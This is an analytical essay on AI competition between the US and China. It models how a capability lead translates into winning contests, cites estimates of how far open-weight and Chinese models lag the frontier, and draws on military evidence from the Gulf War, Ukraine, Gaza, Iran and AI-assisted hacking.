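The American government has publicly supported both racing and restraint. *Triple Risk* quotes President Trump as declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But after discussing AI with President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump did not say what they were. China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in November, but no written statement from the talks included this. Without agreed terms, neither country has anything specific to check.

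AI companies have discussed more specific limits. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) described a proposal to base limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

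The limits would change over time, and OpenAI still considers it imperative to build smarter AI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could delay a company that doesn't have them. Much depends on who decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

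OpenAI's proposal would limit AI's lead over people, not one company's lead over another. It could still affect relative gains, because companies that were behind could catch up if all had to stop at the same level for a while. The leader would therefore give up the most by agreeing, unless it feared losing control of AI more than it valued being ahead. Companies could also keep competing on whatever the proposal doesn't measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to cooperate but warned that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

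## How an edge in capability changes the odds of winning

The three positions disagree first about how steeply a side's chance of winning rises with its advantage, and then about how long the advantage lasts. Someone who expects a side with a 10 percent edge to win 87 percent of contests has a good reason to race for that edge, and a much stronger one than someone who expects it to win 52 percent. Both figures come from the same formula, with a different value for one parameter.

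### The same edge in different contests

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the formula in 1980, in work on lobbying. If two contestants have strengths x and y, the first wins with probability

$$p = \frac{x^m}{x^m + y^m}$$

where m is the decisiveness of the contest. If m is 0, strength makes no difference and each side wins half the time. If m is 1, the contest works like a raffle, in which someone with 11 of the 21 tickets wins 11 times in 21. As m rises, the contest becomes more like an auction, in which the highest bid wins however small the margin.

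| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a 1 percent edge | With a 10 percent edge | With a 50 percent edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 52 percent | 60 percent |
| 5 | 51 percent | 62 percent | 88 percent |
| 20 | 55 percent | 87 percent | over 99 percent |

To win three contests in four, a side has to be three times as strong as its rival if m is 1, about 25 percent stronger if m is 5, and only about 6 percent stronger if m is 20. Whether a small edge can decide a contest therefore depends on m as much as on AI.

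Nobody knows m for contests fought with AI, and its value depends on how one measures strength. If one analyst measures an army by its number of soldiers and another by the square of that number, the first will get an m twice as large from the same battles. For the same reason, a model that scores 10 percent higher on a test doesn't make its owner 10 percent stronger. Estimating m requires records of who won, not test scores alone.

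### When AI makes both sides stronger

In 1989 another economist, Jack Hirshleifer, compared Tullock's ratio form with a difference form, in which the outcome depends on how many units of strength separate the two sides:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x-y)}}$$

Here k has the same role as m. The two forms can give the same odds for today's contest but different odds once AI reaches both sides. In the following table, the sides start with strengths of 11 and 10, m is 5 and k is 0.48, so the stronger side starts with the same chance of winning under both forms.

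| Situation | Strengths | Stronger side's chance, ratio form | Stronger side's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 11 and 10 | 62 percent | 62 percent |
| AI doubles both strengths | 22 and 20 | 62 percent | 72 percent |
| AI adds 10 to both strengths | 21 and 20 | 56 percent | 62 percent |

Giving both sides the same AI can still change the odds of winning. If AI doubles both sides' strength, the odds stay the same when they depend on the ratio of strengths (the ratio form), but shift toward the stronger side when they depend on the difference (the difference form). If AI instead adds the same fixed amount to each side's strength, the odds stay the same under the difference form and shift toward the weaker side under the ratio form.

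Narayanan and Kapoor favour spreading AI widely as a guard against concentrated power. This policy can remove one side's edge in AI and still widen an existing inequality in money or staff. That happens if AI multiplies what each side already has and the absolute difference between them decides the outcome. The policy can also narrow the inequality, as when a chatbot gives a rich litigant and a poor one the same basic legal advice.

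The right form depends on how strength turns into victory. In an election, the winner is decided by the difference in votes. If two campaigns win over 11,000 and 10,000 undecided voters, the first gains a net 1,000 votes. If AI doubles both numbers, the net gain rises to 2,000, which is enough to overturn more close races. This looks like the difference form, at least until the campaigns run out of undecided voters. In a raffle or a lottery for a contract, the odds depend only on each entrant's share of the tickets, so doubling everyone's tickets leaves the odds unchanged.

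Roussel and colleagues also use a difference form for a race to superintelligence, with 1/σ in place of k, where σ is the uncertainty about the technology. A side with a lead of 0.05 wins 56 percent of the time if σ is 0.2 and over 99 percent of the time if σ is 0.01. As σ approaches zero, even the smallest lead becomes a sure win. Decisiveness in this sense measures how little luck affects the outcome, so making a contest more predictable also makes a small edge more valuable.

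### Repetition, luck and bottlenecks

A weak edge becomes a strong one if the sides meet often enough, as in the earlier example of two forecasting firms. A side that wins 55 percent of independent rounds wins a best-of-101 series about 84 percent of the time. For small edges, such a series is about eight times as decisive as a single round, and this multiplier grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

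This result depends heavily on the rounds being independent. Suppose a single event before the series, such as a recession or a change in the weather, sets the stronger side's chance in every round at either 65 or 45 percent, with equal probability. The average is still 55 percent, but the stronger side now wins the best-of-101 series only about 58 percent of the time, because bad luck affects every round instead of averaging out. Voters in an election react to the same scandals and prices, so treating each of the millions of votes as an independent round would greatly exaggerate the value of an edge.

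Luck also weakens an edge within a single contest. Suppose half of all contests are decided by something unrelated to strength, and each side wins those equally often. Even if m is 20 in the other half, a side with a 10 percent edge wins 69 percent of the time overall instead of 87 percent. The irreducible error that Narayanan and Kapoor describe works this way.

Bottlenecks outside AI have a similar effect. A campaign also needs money and a candidate, and an army needs fuel and shells. If AI accounts for a fifth of a side's strength, 10 percent better AI makes that side only about 2 percent stronger overall. Its chance of winning is then 52 percent if m is 5 and 59 percent if m is 20, compared with 62 and 87 percent if it were 10 percent stronger overall. The bottleneck has the same effect as dividing m by five.

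Some bottlenecks are stricter and can remove the advantage of better AI entirely. Suppose two armies can each fire 80 shells a day, and one army's AI finds 110 targets a day while the other's finds 100. The better AI adds nothing. If AI then doubles the number of targets both armies find, shells are still the limit, and the army with more of them wins. This is the strongest version of the normal-technology argument as it applies to contests. The side with better AI may gain nothing from it, but a side that already has plenty of everything else can gain a lot from AI that its rival also has.

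### Quality against numbers

For battles, there is an older formula that deals directly with the trade-off between better weapons and more soldiers. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked it out at the time of the First World War. Suppose A soldiers face B soldiers, everyone can shoot at everyone, and each soldier puts enemies out of action at a rate of a on the first side and b on the second. Each side then loses soldiers in proportion to the other's numbers:

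$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

The quantity aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, where A and B are the two sides' numbers and a and b are their quality. If it is positive, the first side wins, because B reaches zero while A is still positive. A side's fighting strength therefore equals its quality times the square of its numbers, which is why people call this the square law.

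Numbers count twice because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A side with 10 percent better weapons can therefore match its enemy with only about 5 percent fewer troops (1 divided by the square root of 1.1 is about 0.95). An army a third smaller than its enemy would need weapons 2.25 times as good to match it. Where soldiers can fight only one against one, as in a narrow pass, numbers count only once, and 10 percent better weapons offset about 9 percent fewer troops.

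Under the square law, a small edge guarantees victory in a fight to the end, but the winner still takes heavy losses. If 1,000 soldiers with 10 percent better weapons fight 1,000 others to the end, they always win, but only about 300 of them survive. With equal weapons and 1,100 soldiers against 1,000, about 460 of the larger force survive. A commander with the better weapons might therefore avoid the fight if they need an army afterwards.

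In a simple attrition model, if AI doubles the killing rates of both armies, the same side wins with the same number of survivors. But the battle takes half as long, which leaves less time for reinforcements or negotiation. Real commanders retreat, hide and make mistakes, and critics doubt that attrition models describe actual battles well.

### How contests use up absolute gains

The analysis so far assumes that each side's strength is fixed. In practice, contestants choose how much to spend, and their spending can use up the benefits of a better technology.

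Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100 in a ratio contest. If both spend s, one more unit of spending raises a side's chance of winning by m/(4s), which is worth 100m/(4s). Each side keeps spending until that extra unit is worth no more than it costs, at s = 25m. With m = 1, each spends 25, so together they spend half the prize's value, and each can expect a net gain of 50 − 25 = 25. With m = 2, each spends 50, so together they spend the prize's full value and neither can expect a net gain. When m is above 2, no fixed level of spending is stable. Each side has to vary its spending unpredictably, but on average they still spend the prize's full value between them.

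Now suppose AI halves the cost of whatever the rivals do. Each side then spends as much as before and does twice the work, as Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan expect of well-matched lawyers. If AI also makes the contest more decisive, raising m from 1 to 1.5, each side spends 37.5 and expects a net gain of only 12.5, so both are poorer even though AI has made them better at competing.

An edge that only one side has does help that side, though not by much when m is 1. If only one side's spending becomes 10 percent more effective, both still spend about 25, but that side's expected net gain is about 27 and its rival's is about 23. Each side therefore has a reason to want the technology first, even if both would be no worse off without it.

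Hirshleifer pointed out that peace can't last under the ratio form, because if one side spends nothing, the other can take the whole prize with a trivial effort. Peace can last under the difference form. With k = 0.48 and a prize of 100, an extra unit of strength is worth at most 12 to a side that starts level with its rival. If a unit costs 15, neither side competes. If AI cuts the cost to 10, both have a reason to start. Cheap AI can therefore create a contest where there was none. For example, someone who never sued a neighbour because lawyers were too expensive might do so with AI.

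These results support a milder version of the argument that racing is self-defeating, in which both sides end up worse off even if nobody loses control of AI or starts a war. But the spending can still benefit others. When two AI companies spend heavily to outdo each other, for example, their customers get better models.

### From a lag in months to an edge

An edge matters if it outlasts the contest, or if winning lets its holder lock it in. Researchers usually measure a lead in AI as a lag, the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The size of the edge that a lag represents depends on how fast the leader improves.

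A lead of a given length raises the odds of winning more when capability grows faster. Suppose usable capability doubles every year. The leader is then about 26 percent stronger than a rival four months behind and about 59 percent stronger than one eight months behind. In a contest with m = 5, the leader wins 76 percent of the time in the first case and 91 percent in the second. If capability grows by only 10 percent a year, a four-month lead makes the leader about 3 percent stronger, and it wins 54 percent of the time.

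### How far the followers trail

The most detailed recent estimate concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and the best of which are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI found that from January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the frontier model of the time was not clearly better. The lag is the time between the two dates.

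"Not clearly better" is a generous standard. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points are nearly seven months of progress, so six months is probably the better estimate of how far ahead the leaders are.

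The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with a method from school testing, treating AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success is a logistic function of ability minus difficulty. This is the difference form again, with a task as the opponent. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

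CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, but on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the lag was only about two months. Individual tests show why the estimates differ. On a well-known science test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On a private test of translating software tools from one programming language to another, which no developer could have prepared for, they scored 44 and 78 percent. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made the Chinese model look weak.

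*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. If so, a contestant who chose an open model by its scores on public tests would overestimate it, and might not find out until the contest.

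The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, with that of earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. The institute's earlier evaluations had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its studies, includes a later estimate for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. The following table compares these estimates with Epoch AI's longer-run estimate for Chinese models of all kinds.

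| Follower | Measured by | Date | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, general ability | Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models, general ability | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter standard) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, hacking | AISI | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
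| GLM-5.3, hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

How far a Chinese model lags behind American ones depends on the ability being measured. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December 2025 in general ability but a newer one, from February 2026, in hacking. In July, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) after another Chinese model, Kimi K3, finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's ranking of text models while costing 40 percent less. But that same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. At that point, it was reasonable to call the race even when choosing a company's chatbot, but not when planning a military cyberattack.

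Gaps reported as percentages also need careful interpretation. Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford finding that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7 percent apart in performance. That gap may be compatible with a lag of several months, since models get similar scores on easy or nearly solved tests. Without a value for m, the percentage is little help in estimating the odds of winning a contest.

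These figures show no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models rose from three months (2023 to October 2025) to four (early 2026), while AISI's estimate for hacking fell. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months. Pressures on Chinese developers included export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs.

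All these comparisons leave out models that only their developers can test. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so its estimate may be too low. If a company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, a follower four months behind the released model is seven months behind the company. Followers may hold models back too, so the true gap between developers could be larger or smaller than the gap between their released models.

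The measured lag overstates the difference between contestants who can both rent the best model on the market, such as two political parties. The lag matters most to contestants who can't buy from the leader, such as a government under sanctions. The hidden part of the lead matters most when a developer or its own government is one of the contestants.

A model can also be months behind the frontier and still be good enough to win. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them in an update. An attacker in this position has to act before the update arrives, which may be only days away, but does not have to outperform a better AI model. A six-month lag therefore does not help the victim.

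### When a lead locks itself in

Sytsma (2026) models two economies, a leader and a follower, to examine when a temporary head start fades and when it compounds until the follower can no longer catch up. The model, presented in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, is set after the arrival of AI that can do any work people can do.

The model tracks the gaps between the two economies in AI quality, AI deployment and the hardware available to run AI. When investment adjusts slowly, it also tracks a gap in other capital, such as factories. Better AI is easier to deploy, and wider deployment in turn produces experience and data that improve the AI. Higher income also pays for more hardware, which allows more deployment. The follower counteracts these effects by copying the leader's technology, adopting it later and building its own data centres.

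If hardware is plentiful, the core of the model reduces to two equations for the technology gap T and the deployment gap D, once the initial head start is over:

$$\dot T = -e_T T + \beta D, \qquad \dot D = \rho T - e_D D$$

The dots stand for change over time. The terms e_T and e_D are the rates at which each gap would erode by itself, β is how much deployment improves technology, and ρ is how much better technology speeds up deployment. If both gaps erode by themselves, the follower catches up when

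$$e_T \, e_D > \beta\rho$$

that is, when copying and late adoption outweigh the feedback between the two gaps. In a scenario that Sytsma calls a scaling wall, both erosion rates are 0.25 a year, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The left side is about 0.06 and the right side 0.005, so the follower catches up. In another, the development flywheel, both erosion rates are 0.2 but β and ρ are 0.9. The right side is then 0.81 against 0.04, and the gap widens even though the technology leaks to the follower fairly quickly. If AI improves itself, e_T can become negative. The technology gap then grows without any help from deployment, and the follower never catches up.

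A shortage of hardware can rescue the follower, because the leader can't deploy its better AI any faster than it can build data centres. The condition for catching up becomes

$$e_T \,(e_H - \mu) > \beta\mu$$

where e_H is the rate at which the hardware gap erodes and μ is how strongly extra income feeds into hardware. Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario shows the difference. With plentiful hardware, its values would make the gap widen (0.02 against 0.08). With scarce hardware, they make it shrink (0.015 against 0.010), but so slowly that it takes about 30 years to halve. If the leader reinvests more of its income, the shortage stops protecting the follower and becomes another barrier, since only the leader can afford to overcome it.

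Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying parameter values, and the follower eventually caught up in only about 20 percent of them. The length of the head start hardly affected this share. When investment adjusted quickly, the share was about 20 percent for a three-month head start and 22 percent for a two-year one. But a longer head start made a very large gap in wealth more likely. After 20 years, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent of runs with a two-year one.

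The 20 percent figure results largely from the choice of values and is not a forecast. Sytsma drew the growth rate of the technology gap uniformly from a range between −0.3 and 0.5. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so in most runs AI improved itself in a way the follower could not share, which widened the gap. Sytsma let β and ρ range from 0 to 1 because no evidence supports narrower ranges, and typical values from those ranges easily outweigh the erosion rates. Someone who thinks self-improvement unlikely, or who expects deployment to improve AI only slightly, should expect the follower to catch up much more often.

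Extreme dominance depended almost entirely on self-improvement, which was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. In runs where the gap widened but stayed below that level, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. In a ratio contest with m = 1, a side about 30 percent stronger than its rival would win about 57 percent of the time.

The cause of the lead also determined how well a follower could respond. Sytsma tested a package of measures that restricted the leader's access to computing power and its ability to expand, starting when the leader was already five times as rich. A medium-strength version prevented a 100-fold gap in 68 percent of the runs without self-improvement and in 6 percent of those with it. Acting earlier generally worked better, but a follower that acts early often can't yet tell which kind of lead it faces, and some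 of those leads would have faded anyway.

The model leaves out alliances, trade between the two economies, and any loss of control over AI. It also assumes that copying gets no easier as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if a larger gap made catching up faster, a gap that grows without limit in the model would instead level off at a very large size.

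## Evidence from war

Armies have often fought with unequal weapons, but it is hard to measure how much the better weapons helped, because the army that had them usually also had better training, more money and more allies.

### Technology and mistakes in the Gulf War

In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in less than six weeks. Only 240 of the coalition's roughly 795,000 troops died fighting an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands. That is fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Every published forecast of coalition losses had been at least three times too high. Many American strategists concluded that precision weapons and better information had revolutionised war.

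In *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996), the defence analyst Stephen Biddle rejected that conclusion. He compared the usual explanations with new evidence about the ground fighting:

- Air power had destroyed the Iraqi army beforehand. But about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them probably fought back. The whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 in July 1944.
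- American tanks were too advanced for the Iraqis. But US Marines attacked in tanks from the 1960s, without the Army's thermal sights or modern armour, and lost fewer of them than the Army did.
- The coalition outflanked the Iraqis. But its key battles against the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, were frontal attacks on prepared positions.
- The Iraqis were too few, too unskilled or too demoralised. But the Guard fought hard, sometimes with local numbers about equal. Its skills were poor, though Biddle doubted that the gap in skill was much wider than in 1967.

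Biddle's own explanation was that Iraqi mistakes led to far worse results against advanced technology than they would have against older weapons. For example, Guard crews piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand didn't stop shells, and on a flat desert it showed American gunners where to aim. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn of the ground attack, and tank crews had learned during weeks of bombing to shelter away from their vehicles, so many tanks were probably empty when the Americans arrived.

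Biddle tested this with a computer simulation of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which three American cavalry troops destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to enemy fire. He reran the battle with different equipment and different mistakes.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
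| Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |

In Biddle's simulations, correcting only one of the Iraqis' mistakes hardly helped them, but when he corrected both, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles despite their technology. American skill mattered as well. When he changed only the attacking formation, letting it string out, the Americans lost more than 25 vehicles. He concluded that new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but may change little between equally skilled ones. In *Military Power* (2004), he extended the argument to modern land warfare in general, claiming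 that how an army uses cover, disperses its troops and coordinates infantry, tanks and artillery explains results better than its equipment does.

People who credit technology can cite the same table. With the Iraqi mistakes unchanged, removing both American advantages raises losses from 2 to 40, almost as much as correcting the mistakes does. Daryl Press, a political scientist, argued in 1997 that either technology or skill alone would have been enough to produce a lopsided victory. At Wadi al-Batin, he pointed out, Iraqi tanks hit American M1A1s at very close range but could not penetrate their armour. At Burqan, Marines without the most advanced ground weapons routed an Iraqi attack, which suggested that skill could also be enough.

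Biddle's *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) replied that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking. It added that at Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than 11 hits, so the battle was a poor test of a skilled defence, yet they still destroyed four M1A1s. These are good answers, but Press and Biddle were partly asking different questions. Press wanted to explain why the victory was one-sided, and Biddle wanted to explain why so few coalition troops died. Biddle agreed that the coalition's victory had surprised nobody. The Gulf War is therefore good evidence that a huge edge can allow a side to win with few losses, but poor evidence about whether a small edge can decide a close war.

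Biddle's argument may also apply differently to AI, because AI could supply some of the skill that weak armies lack. An automatic sensor might have given the warning that the Iraqi outposts failed to give. If AI mostly helps weak armies avoid such blunders, it could narrow the gap that earlier technology widened.

### How quickly rivals catch up

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in his adoption capacity theory that a military innovation spreads more slowly if each unit costs a lot or if armed forces have to reorganise to use it. Reorganisation is hardest when it threatens a force's idea of its main job or the status of the people who run it. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but the Royal Navy, which was the world's best at using battleships, at first wanted carriers mainly to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese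 navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applied the theory to AI built for specific tasks. If military AI grows out of commercial products, it should spread quickly, because companies in many countries have reasons to develop or copy it. The first army to use it would have only a brief advantage. Armies with equally good software might compete on numbers, with swarms of cheap machines replacing a few expensive ones. But some military software, such as a system for coordinating a whole battle, has no obvious civilian equivalent. Rivals would find such software harder to copy, so the first-mover advantage would be larger. It would also be larger if only the richest countries could afford the computing power.

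In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) doubt that a technology's commercial origins make its military benefits more equal. They argue that a general-purpose technology affects armies broadly and slowly, and that it favours those that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Their main case is electricity. Industrial generators appeared in the 1870s, but even the leading navies didn't use radio and electric gunnery widely until just before the First World War. The US Navy took about 15 years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

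Having a technology first was not enough, either. The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in 1904. Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, it lacked the equipment and training to protect its own messages. German forces intercepted its marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

This history supports the normal-technology view about how long it takes to transform an army. But a few people could use the technology to gain an edge much sooner. British codebreakers read German naval messages during the First World War, and one assessment that Ding and Dafoe quote calls radio intelligence the most important single factor in defeating the U-boats. The codebreakers needed a radio network, but they didn't need good radios in the air force or electric guns in the army. A technology can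 therefore help decide a campaign early on, even if it takes half a century to spread through the armed forces.

### Drones and countermeasures in Ukraine

Russia's war against Ukraine has produced the most evidence about AI in combat. Most of the small drones there use cheap commercial parts, and both sides soon had them, as Horowitz's theory would predict. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*, Russia at first lagged in small drones and then adapted. The Small Wars Journal reported that Ukraine made about 4 million drones in 2025 and planned to make 7 million in 2026.

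Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's force but cause over 80 percent of enemy casualties. If so, each member of a drone unit accounts for about 16 times as many casualties as a soldier elsewhere in the force. This ratio exaggerates the drones' contribution, since other soldiers hold the ground and help find the targets. *America's Drone Delusion* (2025), an essay republished by QOSHE, puts the share of casualties from small drones at up to 70 percent, and only on some parts of the front.

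These figures measure the effect of drones, not of AI, because people still pilot most drones. AI helps mainly when jamming cuts a drone's link to its pilot, because it can keep the drone on course for its target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, 100 drones would hit 75 targets instead of 15, a fivefold edge that is far larger than the 10 percent edges in the earlier examples. But this edge applies only to drones with good software, in conditions where pilots struggle. A year later, Zagorodnyuk still thought fully autonomous weapons were immature and often fell short of expectations.

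The advantage did not stay on one side for long. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that used AI to find its targets. Russia had also found a way to avoid jamming without AI, by steering drones through long fibre-optic cables. Zagorodnyuk writes that both sides now adapt in months, weeks or sometimes days. Each side can recover the other's crashed drones, so a better design soon becomes available to the enemy.

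A better organisation may be harder to copy. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers into a shared map, which can cut the time between seeing a target and firing at it to minutes. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) lists Delta among the war's main AI developments, along with Palantir's software and drones from a company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Delta grew out of work that Ukrainian volunteers and engineers began in 2014. An enemy that captured the software would still have to get thousands of units to feed it reliable information.

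Some military advantages depend on a supplier's cooperation. Russia had been controlling long-range drones through Starlink, an American satellite internet service. In February 2026, Ukraine restricted that use, so Russia lost part of its capability without anyone building a better drone.

Larger numbers can make up for a technical disadvantage. Zoria (2026) reported in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that Ukraine was shooting down 55 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones by September 2026. According to President Zelenskyy, Russia planned to spend $12 billion on such drones and similar weapons in 2027. At a 55 percent interception rate, 45 of every 100 drones get through. If Ukraine raised the rate to 70 percent, Russia could still get 45 through by launching 150. Whether the better defence pays off then depends on what the extra interceptors cost compared with 50 more drones.

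Countermeasures also become less effective over time. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reported in December that Russian guided bombs had become significantly more accurate during the year despite Ukrainian jamming. The researchers attributed this to better satellite equipment. An army can likewise lose an edge in AI when its opponent improves something else.

It's much harder to say whether any of this changed the result. Zagorodnyuk argues that drones currently favour the defender, because they can spot and strike large formations before those formations attack. Russia has responded by sending forward groups of only a few soldiers. Ukraine has been short of infantry, so it would probably have lost more ground without drones. But neither side has turned a lead in drones or AI into a decisive breakthrough. The technology both sides share seems to have mattered more than either side's temporary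 lead, because drones made attacking harder for both armies.

Analysts disagree about whether this is a revolution. Schmidt calls it one of the largest in military history, and Zagorodnyuk thinks it meets the usual definition. An essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, argues that small drones have not fundamentally reshaped war or affected its strategic outcomes. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, doubts that aerial drones will remain decisive, because countermeasures develop so fast. Writers in War on the Rocks, revising some of their earlier views, argue that innovation need not amount to revolution. The sceptics have a good case if a revolution has to produce quick victories, but Zagorodnyuk's is stronger if it only has to make old ways of fighting fail.

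### Finding targets in Gaza and Iran

AI has also helped armies choose targets. In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system now produced 100 a day. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The magazine's sources said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database.

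By Kochavi's figures, Israel could find targets more than 700 times as fast as before. Hamas never had a comparable system. Yet the war lasted two years, and Hamas still existed when a ceasefire began in October 2025. A list of targets is useful only if the targets are correctly identified and destroying them brings victory closer. Hamas could also hide in tunnels, where aerial surveillance was much less effective.

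The United States used AI on a larger scale against Iran. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the American and Israeli campaign, which began on February 28, 2026. The Washington Post reported that Maven, a Palantir system that included Anthropic's Claude, helped find and rank targets. Maven probably made planning faster, but the United States also had far better aircraft, missiles and intelligence, and would have controlled the air without AI. Its lead did not protect it from cheap weapons. Zagorodnyuk notes that Iranian drones struck bases and infrastructure across the Middle East, and that American forces have been studying Ukrainian methods for stopping them.

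Maven also shows how slowly even a willing military adopts AI. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to analyse drone video. In 2018 Horowitz considered it one of the easier uses to adopt, since it threatened no powerful group within the armed forces. It still took almost nine years to reach a central role in a major campaign. This supports the normal-technology view. But Iran had no such system ready in 2026, so the US had an edge in that war despite slow adoption.

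### Hacking with an unreleased model

The idea that slow adoption protects people from sudden shifts of power is weakest for cyber operations. An army needs years to retrain its soldiers, but a small team at an AI company or intelligence agency could use a new model on the day it finishes training.

Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic shared through Project Glasswing in April 2026, came close to this situation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit known software flaws. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the same trend, so Mythos Preview's lead over it was about four or five months.

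The gain in finding new flaws was less clear. Among 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered participants up to $100 million in free usage, so they may have found more because they searched more. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

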